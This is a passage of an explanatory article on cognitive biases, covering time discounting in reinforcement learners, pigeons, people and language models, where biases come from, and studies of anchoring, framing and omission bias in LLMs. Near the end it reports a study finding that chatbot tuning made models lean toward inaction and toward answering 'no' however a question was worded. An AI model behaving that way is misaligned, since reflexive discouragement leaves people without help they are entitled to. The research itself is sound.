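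Enke and colleagues conclude that even people with exponential preferences would make hyperbolic choices because of such mistakes. Their evidence is strong for experiments with money, but such mistakes don't explain everything called hyperbolic discounting. The office workers who planned to eat fruit and then took a waffle didn't have to multiply anything, so appetite, or a short-sighted part of the mind, seems a better explanation of their choice.

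If hyperbolic choices are arithmetic mistakes, an AI that calculates accurately won't make them, but one that answers without working through the numbers might.

### What a programmer could set

Standard reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from reward, discounts future rewards exponentially. The AI estimates the value of its present situation as the next reward plus a fixed number g times the value of the situation that follows, so a reward D steps away is multiplied by g^D. Programmers choose g, so discounting is at least partly an exception to the argument that nobody can remove biases by editing the source code.

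The brain may have something similar. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that, in the circuit it examined, the shape of dopamine neurons' response determines the discount rate. If so, evolution could adjust this rate directly, without locating any learned concept.

Programmers can't choose g solely by how far ahead they want the AI to look, because g also affects how stable the learning is. With a g of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%. An AI that carries out long projects needs a g much closer to 1, or some other way of taking distant rewards into account.

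An AI programmed to discount exponentially might still behave inconsistently. Its forecasts might be poor, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, or its designers might give it several time scales because it learns better that way. Fedus and colleagues built a system that learned many exponential valuations at once and combined them to approximate a hyperbolic curve. To their surprise, learning several valuations often improved performance on Atari video games, compared with a strong existing system, whether or not the discounting was hyperbolic. Engineers therefore have a reason to use several time scales even if they aren't trying to copy human preferences.

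Whether such an AI would change its mind as rewards approached would depend on how it turned its valuations into decisions. If it averaged them, it would probably reverse its preferences, as in the example with two learners. If it based its choices on only one valuation and used the others just to help it learn, it wouldn't reverse for that reason. The designers of a brain-like AGI could seemingly control this, provided they knew it mattered. Stopping the AI from misjudging distant events would be harder. An AI that noticed its own inconsistency might also try to get rid of it.

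### Offering money to language models

Researchers have measured discounting in language models mostly by asking them to choose between imaginary sums of money. In an early study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number of tokens later. GPT-3.5's willingness to wait an extra three years did not change as the larger reward rose from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. GPT-4 did respond to the amounts, but it was much less patient than people are. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering made it more patient.

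*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) asked nine models to choose between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. To be included in the analysis, a model had to prefer some money to none and value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. Only three passed. The paper fitted hyperbolic curves to their choices and found that all three discounted the future more steeply than people do.

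The best-known result comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out the delayed amount that made the model equally likely to choose either option, then tested how well hyperbolic and exponential curves fitted these amounts. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, while the exponential curve fitted badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. As in the earlier study, the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

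Mazeika and colleagues regard hyperbolic discounting in a model as highly significant because a hyperbolic curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. However, that weight depends on the discount rate, k. A hyperbolic discounter with a large k gives very little weight to next year, so the shape of the curve doesn't show how patient a model is.

Later studies found that models were more patient, but not much more consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire and found discount rates (k) below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, a reward loses half its value in more than 200 days for the models and in about 77 days for people. Step-by-step reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, more biased towards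 the present, but it made an 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

They also gave Qwen3-4B an investment problem with a deadline. It could choose $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, but in the crucial cases the money was needed within one to five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. It chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options rather than the amount of money. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models, chose sensibly 95–100% of the time. But the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

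Some models don't have a recognizable discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for a longer delay. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected, but it discounted only weakly over short delays, which is the opposite of the human pattern, where the curve is steepest at the start.

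In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues instructed 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how much their choices changed. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, shifted almost as much as possible. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied from trial to trial.

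These studies used different questions and different models, which may explain why some found language models less patient than people and others found them more patient. But GPT-4o's results also differed between two of the studies. Its choices followed a smooth hyperbolic curve when it chose between $1,000 and a larger sum, but were nearly random when it chose between small sums in cents. Its choices would probably have been more consistent if it had a settled attitude to waiting.

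### A preference or imitated text?

A language model's choices may fit a hyperbola because the model has a preference, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model learned the pattern from human writing. People discount hyperbolically, and economists have written a great deal about it, so a model that predicts text better should also reproduce the curve better. This would explain why the fit improved with scale. Goli and Singh's results in different languages are also consistent with it. Both GPT models made more patient choices in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special tense, and earlier research had found that speakers of those languages save and plan more.

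Another possibility is that the model uses simple interest. Someone with a hyperbolic curve will give up $1,000 now for 1,000 × (1 + kD) dollars after a delay of D. This is also the formula for simple interest, which adds the same sum every year. A model that treated 50% a year as a fair return would require $3,500 after five years under simple interest and about $7,600 under compound interest. Its choices would fit a hyperbola perfectly in the first case and an exponential curve in the second. The shape of the curve would come from how the model calculated interest, and its choices might not reflect any dislike of waiting.

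The remaining possibility is that the pattern comes from learning to calculate. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a very small language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. These are the sums that an exponential discounter would need to do. The training data contained no English text or human choices. In one version of the data, numbers appeared as often as they do in everyday life, where small amounts of money are far more common than large ones.

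The researchers then gave the trained model the sums for pairs of delayed payments, recorded its internal activity, and used a statistical model to predict from this activity which payment people had chosen.

| Basis of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained, first data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic model, answers removed and signs scrambled | 60.7% | 80.1% |
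| Arithmetic model, untrained | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3's internal activity, choices described in words | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3's stated choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |

So human text isn't necessary for a network to contain information that predicts human choices. The small model's internal representation of the discount factor also resembled a hyperbolic curve, with a k of 0.08, within the usual human range. The exact number means little, because the researchers had reduced hundreds of dimensions to one and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

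The results also don't show that the small model discounts hyperbolically, because it never chose anything. The comparison with the hyperbolic formula favors the network, because the statistical model learned to predict human choices from hundreds of internal measurements, whereas the formula has very few adjustable parts. A network can also represent what is needed to predict a human preference without having that preference. The internal activity of Llama 3, a much larger model from Meta, predicted human choices extremely well, but when the researchers asked the model which payment it preferred, its answers had almost nothing in common with people's.

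The best evidence for something more than imitation is that researchers can change a model's choices by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity that distinguished short-term from long-term choices. Shifting the activity in that direction made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, and shifting it the other way made the model favour the short term. Time preference therefore has some identifiable basis in the network, but a model that had only learned how patient and impatient people write would presumably need such a representation too.

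Imitation and arithmetic seem more likely to explain language models' hyperbolic choices than a real preference for sooner rewards. A language model has no use for $1,000, and it doesn't have to wait when it chooses the later payment. The experiments that fitted hyperbolic curves always offered the smaller sum immediately, so they couldn't show whether a model's choice would change as a reward drew near.

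A simple improvement would be to offer the same two rewards at several distances in the future, as in the example of 100 and 120. But a model could have read about that experiment as well. A more informative test would be to give an AI agent a long task with a real budget, let it plan to save part of the budget for later, and see whether it abandons the plan when a quick gain becomes available.

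## Which human biases are built into the brain and which come from culture?

An AI that copied the brain's design might share the biases that come from that design, but not necessarily those that people pick up from their culture. Some biases may have a third source, ordinary experience, which would lead any learner roughly like us to the same errors. In the same way, people everywhere could have learned to expect a dropped cup to fall without a special gene or a teacher, because cups fall everywhere. An AI that learned as the brain does would probably also develop the biases that come from experience.

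A bias that every society shares isn't necessarily innate, and one that varies between societies may still depend on brain machinery that doesn't vary. People speak thousands of languages, for example, but a child can learn any of them because of an innate ability that kittens lack.

No single kind of evidence can settle where a bias comes from. A bias found in pigeons can't depend on human culture, but pigeons learn too, and they may make the same error for a different reason. If two societies differ in a bias, experience probably matters, though it is hard to say which experience. Twin studies can show that genes affect how much people differ in a bias, but not why people are biased at all. Young children have had less time to learn a bias, but a four-year-old has already learned a great deal. Innate traits such as puberty can also appear later, so a bias that is absent in young children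 could still be innate.

### An illusion that some people may not see

The Müller-Lyer illusion is an error of vision, not of reasoning, but psychologists often use it to show how deeply culture affects the mind. A line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line with fins that spread outwards. Segall and colleagues (1966) tested people in 16 societies by lengthening the line that looked shorter until the two seemed equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers from the Kalahari needed no measurable difference. Henrich and colleagues highlighted these results in a 2010 review of psychology's reliance on Western subjects. Segall and colleagues suggested that people who grow up among square rooms and sharp corners learn to see angles in a way that produces the illusion.

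Later evidence suggests that the Müller-Lyer illusion does not come from culture. Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in India who had been blind since birth, within two days of the surgery that gave them sight. The children already saw the illusion, before they could have learned much about how corners look. Amir and Firestone (2025) add that several other species are susceptible to it, and they argue that the older cross-cultural data are much less consistent than the usual account implies. If they are right, the most famous example of culture changing perception may largely reflect how researchers ran the tests. Differences in reasoning biases between societies could also reflect how the tests were run.

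### Impatient pigeons

The animal evidence is particularly good for hyperbolic discounting. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. The green key gave at least two seconds at a food hopper after a delay. The white key gave four seconds, but the delay was four seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so it couldn't make up for a smaller meal by fitting in more trials.

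All six birds preferred the small meal when it was available almost immediately. When the researchers lengthened both delays equally, all six switched to the large meal, as people do when both rewards are far off. When the researchers shortened the delays again, four birds went back to the small meal, but two kept choosing the large one, perhaps out of habit.

A reversal shows that the birds' discounting wasn't exponential, but it doesn't show that the curve was a hyperbola. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, tested the shape more directly. They adjusted one of the delays until an animal chose the two rewards about equally often. If A₁ is the smaller reward, with delay D₁, and A₂ is the larger one, the hyperbolic formula predicts that this will happen when:

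D₂ = (A₂ / A₁) × D₁ + (A₂ / A₁ − 1) / k

If discounting is hyperbolic and the larger reward is twice the size of the smaller one, each extra second before the smaller reward should make the animal willing to wait two extra seconds for the larger one. If the larger reward is three times the size, the animal should accept three extra seconds. Under exponential discounting, it should accept only one, whatever the sizes. In both pigeons and rats, the number of seconds depended on the ratio of the rewards, which fits hyperbolic discounting and rules out exponential discounting.

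The results in monkeys are less clear. *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* reports that an exponential curve fitted the choices of three macaques better than a hyperbolic one in 85% of cases, although the difference in fit was usually small. Three animals is a small sample, but macaques are much more closely related to us than pigeons are. If people had simply inherited hyperbolic discounting from a distant ancestor that we share with pigeons, macaques should have it too.

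Animals and people also discount on very different time scales. *Delay discounting*, a review of the animal research by Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green (2016), found that a hyperbola-like curve describes many species, but that animals discount over seconds while people say they would wait months or years. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that food loses 75% of its value to a pigeon in the first second of delay. On a hyperbolic curve, that means a k of 3 per second, so the food loses half its value in a third of a second. The human figure given earlier was about 77 days, roughly 20 million times as long. Given that gap, a similar curve is weak evidence for a similar mechanism. *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats* (2004) also found that neither pigeons nor rats reliably discounted large rewards less steeply than small ones, as people do.

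Some of the animals' impatience may come from misunderstanding the experiment. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes three experiments in which rats took the larger, later reward only 20% of the time and pigeons only 3%, though it contained three times as much food. Animals in such experiments pay attention to the wait before the food but almost ignore the wait after it. Suppose one option gives one pellet after 2 seconds, the other gives three pellets after 12 seconds, and each trial lasts a minute either way. The second option gives three times as much food per minute. But an animal that counts only the time before the food will treat the first option as half a pellet per second and the second as a quarter, and choose the first.

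This rule divides the size of the reward by the delay, which produces something close to a hyperbola. It would work fairly well in the wild, where an animal that finishes one meal can usually start looking for the next. So hyperbolic discounting might be an error that many learners using this shortcut would develop, even if their brains otherwise differed.

### Discounting in 61 countries

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin et al., 2022) surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between receiving about a tenth of the average monthly household income immediately and 10% more in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). Later questions tested for five kinds of inconsistency. One was present bias, in which someone prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one.

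People discounted the future in all the countries studied. On a scale from 0 for the most patient answers to 19 for the least patient, national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. All five inconsistencies appeared in every country, and 54% of people showed at least one. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in overall scores and only 8% of the variation in present bias, so nationality was a weak predictor of whether someone was present-biased.

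This is strong evidence that present bias exists outside the West, but not that everyone has it. Even the most common inconsistency, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in only 40% of participants. The sums were also hypothetical, and a test of present bias can't distinguish hyperbolic discounting from other discount curves that are steep at the start.

Culture and circumstances seem to matter more for impatience. *Universal time preference*, which pools several international surveys, generally finds the most patience in English-speaking countries and in central and northern Europe. Researchers disagree about the reason. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted future money much more steeply where inflation was extremely high, which makes sense because money promised for next year may be worth very little by then. But *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in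 the Future* cites a survey of students in 45 countries in which patience had little or no connection with income, inflation or interest rates and was more closely related to cultural attitudes to time.

People in every society discount delayed rewards, but this tendency could be learned rather than innate. Everywhere, people sometimes break promises, lose things and die, so anyone could learn from experience to distrust a delayed reward.

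### Monkeys with money

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) tested capuchin monkeys for it by teaching them to trade tokens for food. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of food and added a second piece half the time. Another showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys traded about 70% of their tokens with the experimenter who sometimes added a piece. Since the monkeys had no previous experience of money, Chen and colleagues concluded that loss aversion extends beyond humans.

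Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three further experiments with monkeys and humans and argued for a different explanation, that the two options differed in how long the monkeys had to wait for the food. If taking a piece away delays the food even briefly, an impatient animal will avoid the experimenter who does it, whether or not it minds losses.

Researchers have also reported framing effects in capuchins, which, like people, choose the safer option when an outcome looks like a gain and gamble when it looks like a loss. But *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory* describes two macaques that did the reverse, gambling more often when they could win tokens than when they could lose them. People often think a wine tastes better if it costs more, but *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports that capuchins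 don't seem to judge food by its price. The human bias may depend on experience of shops where better things tend to be more expensive.

Closely related species can also differ. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of risky choice in animals, describes an experiment in which apes chose between a bowl that always hid four pieces of food and one that hid either one or seven. Chimpanzees preferred the gamble and bonobos preferred the safe bowl. One explanation is that chimpanzees live mainly on fruit, a less reliable food than the plants bonobos eat. The two species are equally close relatives of ours, so a researcher who tested only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what humans inherited.

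### Swapping biscuits in Tanzania

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more because they own it. In a 1989 experiment, Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had, while people who could choose either item split roughly evenly.

In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014), Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues repeated this test with 91 adults from the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania. Some Hadza live near a village that tourists can easily reach, and they sell the tourists bows and arrows. Others live in areas where it can take days to find a camp. The researchers gave each person one of two kinds of biscuits, then one of two lighters, and offered to swap each item for the alternative. Because they assigned the items at random, people with no endowment effect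 should have swapped about half the time. The isolated Hadza swapped 53% of the time, but those near the village swapped only 25%.

This comparison is more informative than most because the two Hadza groups have similar genes and largely the same culture, and differ mainly in where they live. It shows that experience can make a large difference to the endowment effect, but Apicella and colleagues stress that it doesn't show which experience matters. The Hadza near the village had bought and sold things, encountered new goods and watched how Westerners behave.

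Manners could even explain the difference between the two groups. *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, a study of exchange among the Kanak people of New Caledonia, suggests that the Hadza who knew Western customs treated the biscuits as a gift that would be rude to hand back. The isolated Hadza share almost everything, and someone who owns two knives has to give one up, so they would not have worried about seeming rude. If so, owning the biscuits may not have changed how much anyone valued them.

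The evidence from children and other primates is mixed. Apicella and colleagues cite studies that found the endowment effect in young children and capuchin monkeys. Chimpanzees showed it for food but not for toys, and for tools only when they could use them immediately to get food. Orangutans didn't show it even for food. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the necessary machinery is very old but that experience determines whether it produces the bias. That may well be true, but almost any result would fit it, because a lack of the right experiences could explain any case where the bias is absent.

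### Anchoring, availability and motivated reasoning

Anchoring is hard to test in animals because the usual experiments ask for numerical estimates, so the best evidence comes from comparing groups of people. The Many Labs replications tested 36 groups, 11 of them outside the United States, and found clear anchoring. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that, across the project's experiments, the results depended much more on the effect being tested than on who the participants were. But the participants were mostly students and internet users, nearly all of whom would have spent years at school answering questions with numbers in them. If anchoring comes from limited computing time, it should also appear in people with little schooling, so testing them would be a good check.

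The evidence about where availability bias comes from is thin and mostly indirect. Ludvig and colleagues (2014) had pigeons and people learn about gambles by playing them. Both took more risks for large rewards than for small ones, as if the best and worst outcomes they had experienced counted for too much. This resembles the human experiments in which extreme results came to mind first, though researchers can't check whether the same happens in pigeons. Culture clearly affects which examples people remember. Only people who read English can misjudge how many English words have r as the third letter, and newspapers influence which causes of death seem common. The tendency to judge by what comes to mind could still be the same across cultures.

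The nearest thing to motivated reasoning in animals is a tendency to like something less after rejecting it. Egan and colleagues (2007) let capuchin monkeys and four-year-olds choose between two treats they seemed to like equally, then let them choose between the rejected treat and a third one they had seemed to like just as much. Both the monkeys and the children tended to avoid the rejected treat, as if they had persuaded themselves that they didn't want it.

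Keith Chen, one of the economists who studied the token-trading capuchins, pointed out a flaw in this design. Suppose a monkey has slight preferences among treats A, B and C that the experimenter hasn't noticed. If it picks A over B, only three rankings are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is above B in two of them, so the monkey will choose C over B about two thirds of the time even if its preferences haven't changed.

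Egan and colleagues answered this in 2010 by hiding the treats during the first choice, so that the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. The effect remained in both monkeys and children. This suggests that choosing something can change how much an animal values the alternative, even without culture or an audience to impress. Defending a bad research plan is very different, though, because the monkeys changed what they liked and not necessarily what they believed.

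Culture seems to influence which conclusions people find attractive. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined many studies of whether people see themselves too favourably and found a clear bias among Westerners but none, on average, among East Asians. Critics reply that East Asians do overrate themselves, but on qualities that their culture admires. If the critics are right, desire distorts belief in both groups, and culture changes what people want to believe.

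### Do twin studies show that biases are innate?

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, and the twins' upbringings were equally similar in both cases, doubling the gap gives a rough estimate:

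heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Twin studies can estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. For example, correlations of 0.25 and 0.125 would give a heritability of 0.25. Cesarini and colleagues (2012) tested Swedish twins for several well-known decision biases, including loss aversion, and estimated that genetic differences explained roughly 20–30% of the variation. The rest reflects experience, chance and measurement error.

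Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, used findings like these in 2022 to argue against shard theory and Turner's claim that genes can't directly specify most biases. Miller argued that nearly every psychological trait that researchers can measure reliably is heritable, including how steeply people discount the future and what mistakes they make as investors. He cited an analysis of more than 14 million pairs of twins in which the average heritability across thousands of traits was 0.49. He also noted that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few simple rewards and everything else came from learning.

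Turner answered that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, although there was no evolutionary reason for mathematics to be wired in. Genes could affect it by changing how quickly certain parts of the brain learn, and he expected similar explanations for biases. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait and said that shard theory doesn't predict otherwise.

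Byrnes thought that learning could explain why heritability rises with age. A girl might have inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but a sheltered childhood that never exposes her to any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across those ideas and adopt them. Her genes then have more influence on her politics than they did when she was a child, even though she learned all her opinions.

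These replies seem right, because heritability and hardwiring are different. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but many of the people with fewer have had accidents, so the heritability of finger number can be low. Conversely, people learn to play basketball, but skill at it could be highly heritable because tall people are more likely to play and do well. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture. If every Swede learned the same bias at school to the same degree, a study of Swedish twins couldn't detect the school's influence.

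Miller's better argument doesn't depend on heritability. Genes build spines, lungs, immune systems and the extra eyes that jumping spiders use to detect predators behind them, all by processes that scientists barely understand. He therefore thinks it is rash to say that genes can't build a particular fear or bias just because nobody can see how. Turner agrees that evolution favours minds that tend to behave in useful ways. He denies only that it could select for something as specific as vulnerability to the framing effect without changing anything else.

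Miller and Turner were partly answering different questions. Miller asked what a trait evolved to do, and Turner asked how it develops in each person. Turner's question, which twin studies can't answer, matters more for working out what an AI would inherit, because programmers would copy a process of development and not the evolutionary history behind it.

### Where each bias probably comes from

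The evidence that culture is not the whole cause of a bias is generally stronger than the evidence on whether the bias is innate or something any similar brain would learn. The judgements below also draw on the experiments and computer models described in earlier sections.

| Bias | Best evidence about its origin | Likeliest source | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Large effects in Many Labs samples from several countries; a computer model of memory that anchors without wanting anything | An error that similar learners would develop because of limited computation or the way memory combines examples | Fairly sure that it doesn't depend on one culture; unsure of the mechanism |
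| Availability | People and pigeons both give extreme outcomes too much weight | The way memory works, with culture supplying many of the examples | Not very sure, because the evidence is thin and indirect |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Preference reversals in all six pigeons; present bias in all 61 countries | Basic ways of valuing delayed rewards, innate or learned from any ordinary environment; culture and circumstances affect the degree | Very sure that it doesn't require human culture; unsure whether people and pigeons share a mechanism |
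| Motivated reasoning | Wishful thinking about electric shocks; capuchins and children that devalue what they reject | Reward that influences thinking, with culture affecting what people want to believe | Moderately sure that desire plays a part; unsure how much is innate |
| Endowment effect | Isolated Hadza swapped 53% of the time and those with more outside contact 25% | Experience, perhaps acting on an older tendency to avoid losses | Fairly sure that experience matters; unsure which experience |

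## Do AI models trained on human text pick up human biases?

A language model could learn human errors without having human motives, because reproducing common mistakes helps it predict what people write. The writers may have made those mistakes because they were rushed, vain or afraid, but the model can learn them from the text alone.

A model can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) argues that language models don't check where text came from or whether it repeats something they have already seen. In the paper's example, three collections of text discuss whether a government should increase military spending. Together they contain four different arguments for and six against, so someone who counted each argument once would oppose the increase. But all four arguments in favour appear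 in all three collections, while only two of the opposing arguments do and the other four appear once each. Arguments in favour therefore appear 12 times and arguments against 10 times, which pushes the model towards supporting the increase. This resembles availability bias, although the model has no vivid memories and doesn't care about military spending.

A model could show the same anchoring bias as people even if its training text contained no bad estimates. Writers seldom mention a number for no reason, and a number in one sentence often reappears in the next. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that a recent number will appear again. That is a sensible way to predict text, but it leads to errors when the number is random, such as one from a slot machine.

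### The first large surveys

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. In each test, a model played a manager and made the same decision twice, once with something added that might bias it. In an anchoring test, for example, the model played a marketing manager deciding what percentage to allocate to promoting a new service. In one of the two versions, it first had to say whether it intended to allocate more than 87%.

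The scores ranged from −1 to 1, with positive scores for errors in the same direction as human errors. The average was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, and 19 of the 20 models showed anchoring. Larger and more capable models weren't clearly less biased. Two biases had negative average scores, including status quo bias, because the models tended to prefer change.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested another large group of models for eight biases and found answers consistent with human bias in 18–57% of cases, depending on the model. By then it was fairly clear that language models often make errors that look human, but the source of those errors was still unclear.

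### Pretraining or tuning?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example requests and good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage causes biases by swapping the instruction data between two models.

The models were T5, with 11 billion parameters, and OLMo, with 7 billion. Their developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions, Flan and Tulu-2. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random settings, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same collection should have shown similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, whereas biases from pretraining should have been similar in models that shared a pretrained base.

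Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did. Models with the same base had overall patterns of bias about 11% closer to each other than to those of models with the other base. Sharing instruction data made the patterns only about 4% closer. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same tendency.

These differences are small, so something else must explain much of the variation between models. Some of it was chance, because a different random setting could raise a bias score from near zero to much higher, even with the same base model and data.

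The pretrained models often showed very little bias. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before its original tuning and 0.50 afterwards. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most T5 models still scored positive and most OLMo models still scored negative. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that tuning then brings out. The low scores before tuning may also mean that untuned models follow questions too poorly for a bias to show.

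Even if biases come from pretraining, they may not come from human errors in the text. T5 and OLMo differ in size and network design as well as in training text. Pretraining the same network on different texts would isolate the effect of the text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

There is better evidence that pretraining is enough to produce anchoring. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small models that had no instruction tuning, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with prompts that imitated the wheel of fortune experiment. In one prompt, a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, and the model had to judge whether the percentage of United Nations members that are Asian countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimate the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely the model was to give each answer from 0% to 100%. The higher anchor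 usually raised the average answer, and the median effect across the six models was about 7 percentage points. The effect on people in the original experiment was 20 points, but that experiment asked about African countries, a question Valencia-Clavijo left out of the averages because the models' training data might have discussed it.

Other biases seem to come from the later training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. It tested for omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. The models favoured doing nothing more than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say "no" both when asked whether to report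 a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet.

The researchers compared models with and without the tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this tuning probably caused both biases. That is plausible, since developers want chatbots to be cautious, and a cautious chatbot could easily learn to discourage people from acting. If so, the models' omission bias looks like an exaggerated version of the human one but has a different cause.

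The two studies can both be right. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall patterns across 32 biases, and those patterns could follow pretraining even if tuning caused a few of the biases. They also tuned their models only on example requests and answers, whereas developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers as well. Language models' biases probably have no single source.

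Researchers can also deliberately train a model on human choices. In a 2025 Nature paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they tuned on more than 10 million choices from about 160 psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models do. A language model can therefore learn to reproduce human choices, including mistakes, when trained to do so, but this doesn't show that ordinary training has the same result or that Centaur makes those mistakes for the same reasons people do.

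### Anchoring persists, but other biases point the other way

More recent models look much less like people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of the manager tests from Malberg and colleagues' survey, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered each version of a test ten times, which allowed Kraishan to compare average answers instead of relying on a single one. The score is:

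score = k × (average answer with the biasing element − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the human direction is positive. Suppose a manager can allocate from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, which makes 11 options. If a high anchor raises the average choice from option 5 to option 6.6, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16, which here means the anchor added 16 percentage points to the allocation.

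| Bias | Average score | Pattern across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human direction in all seven; statistically reliable |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite direction in all seven; statistically reliable |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Opposite direction in all seven, but results differ greatly between tests |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Opposite direction in all seven; not statistically reliable |
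| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Opposite direction in all seven; not statistically reliable |
| Availability | −0.04 | Slightly negative in six and slightly positive in one |

(Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. Escalation of commitment is much the same as the sunk cost fallacy.)

A negative score still indicates a bias. A model that ignored the wording of a question would score 0 for framing. One that scores −0.34 changes its answer because of the wording, but in the opposite direction from most people. A test that only checked for the human error would wrongly count this as a success.

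A negative score isn't always a mistake, though. Kraishan points out that a model that chose the option with the best average payoff would score negatively on the loss aversion tests. These models may therefore have learned to be more rational than people about losses, although five tests are too few to be sure.

The reversal in framing is hard to explain. Malberg and colleagues had found an average score of +0.41 with tests from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained newer models so hard to avoid human errors that the models now overcorrect. That would fit an earlier finding that some human-like errors in OpenAI's older models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. But Kraishan also used far fewer tests and a different scoring method. Running one of the 2024 models through the new procedure would be a simple check. If its framing score stayed positive, the models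 have probably changed, whereas a negative score would make the method the more likely explanation.

### More reasoning didn't reduce the biases

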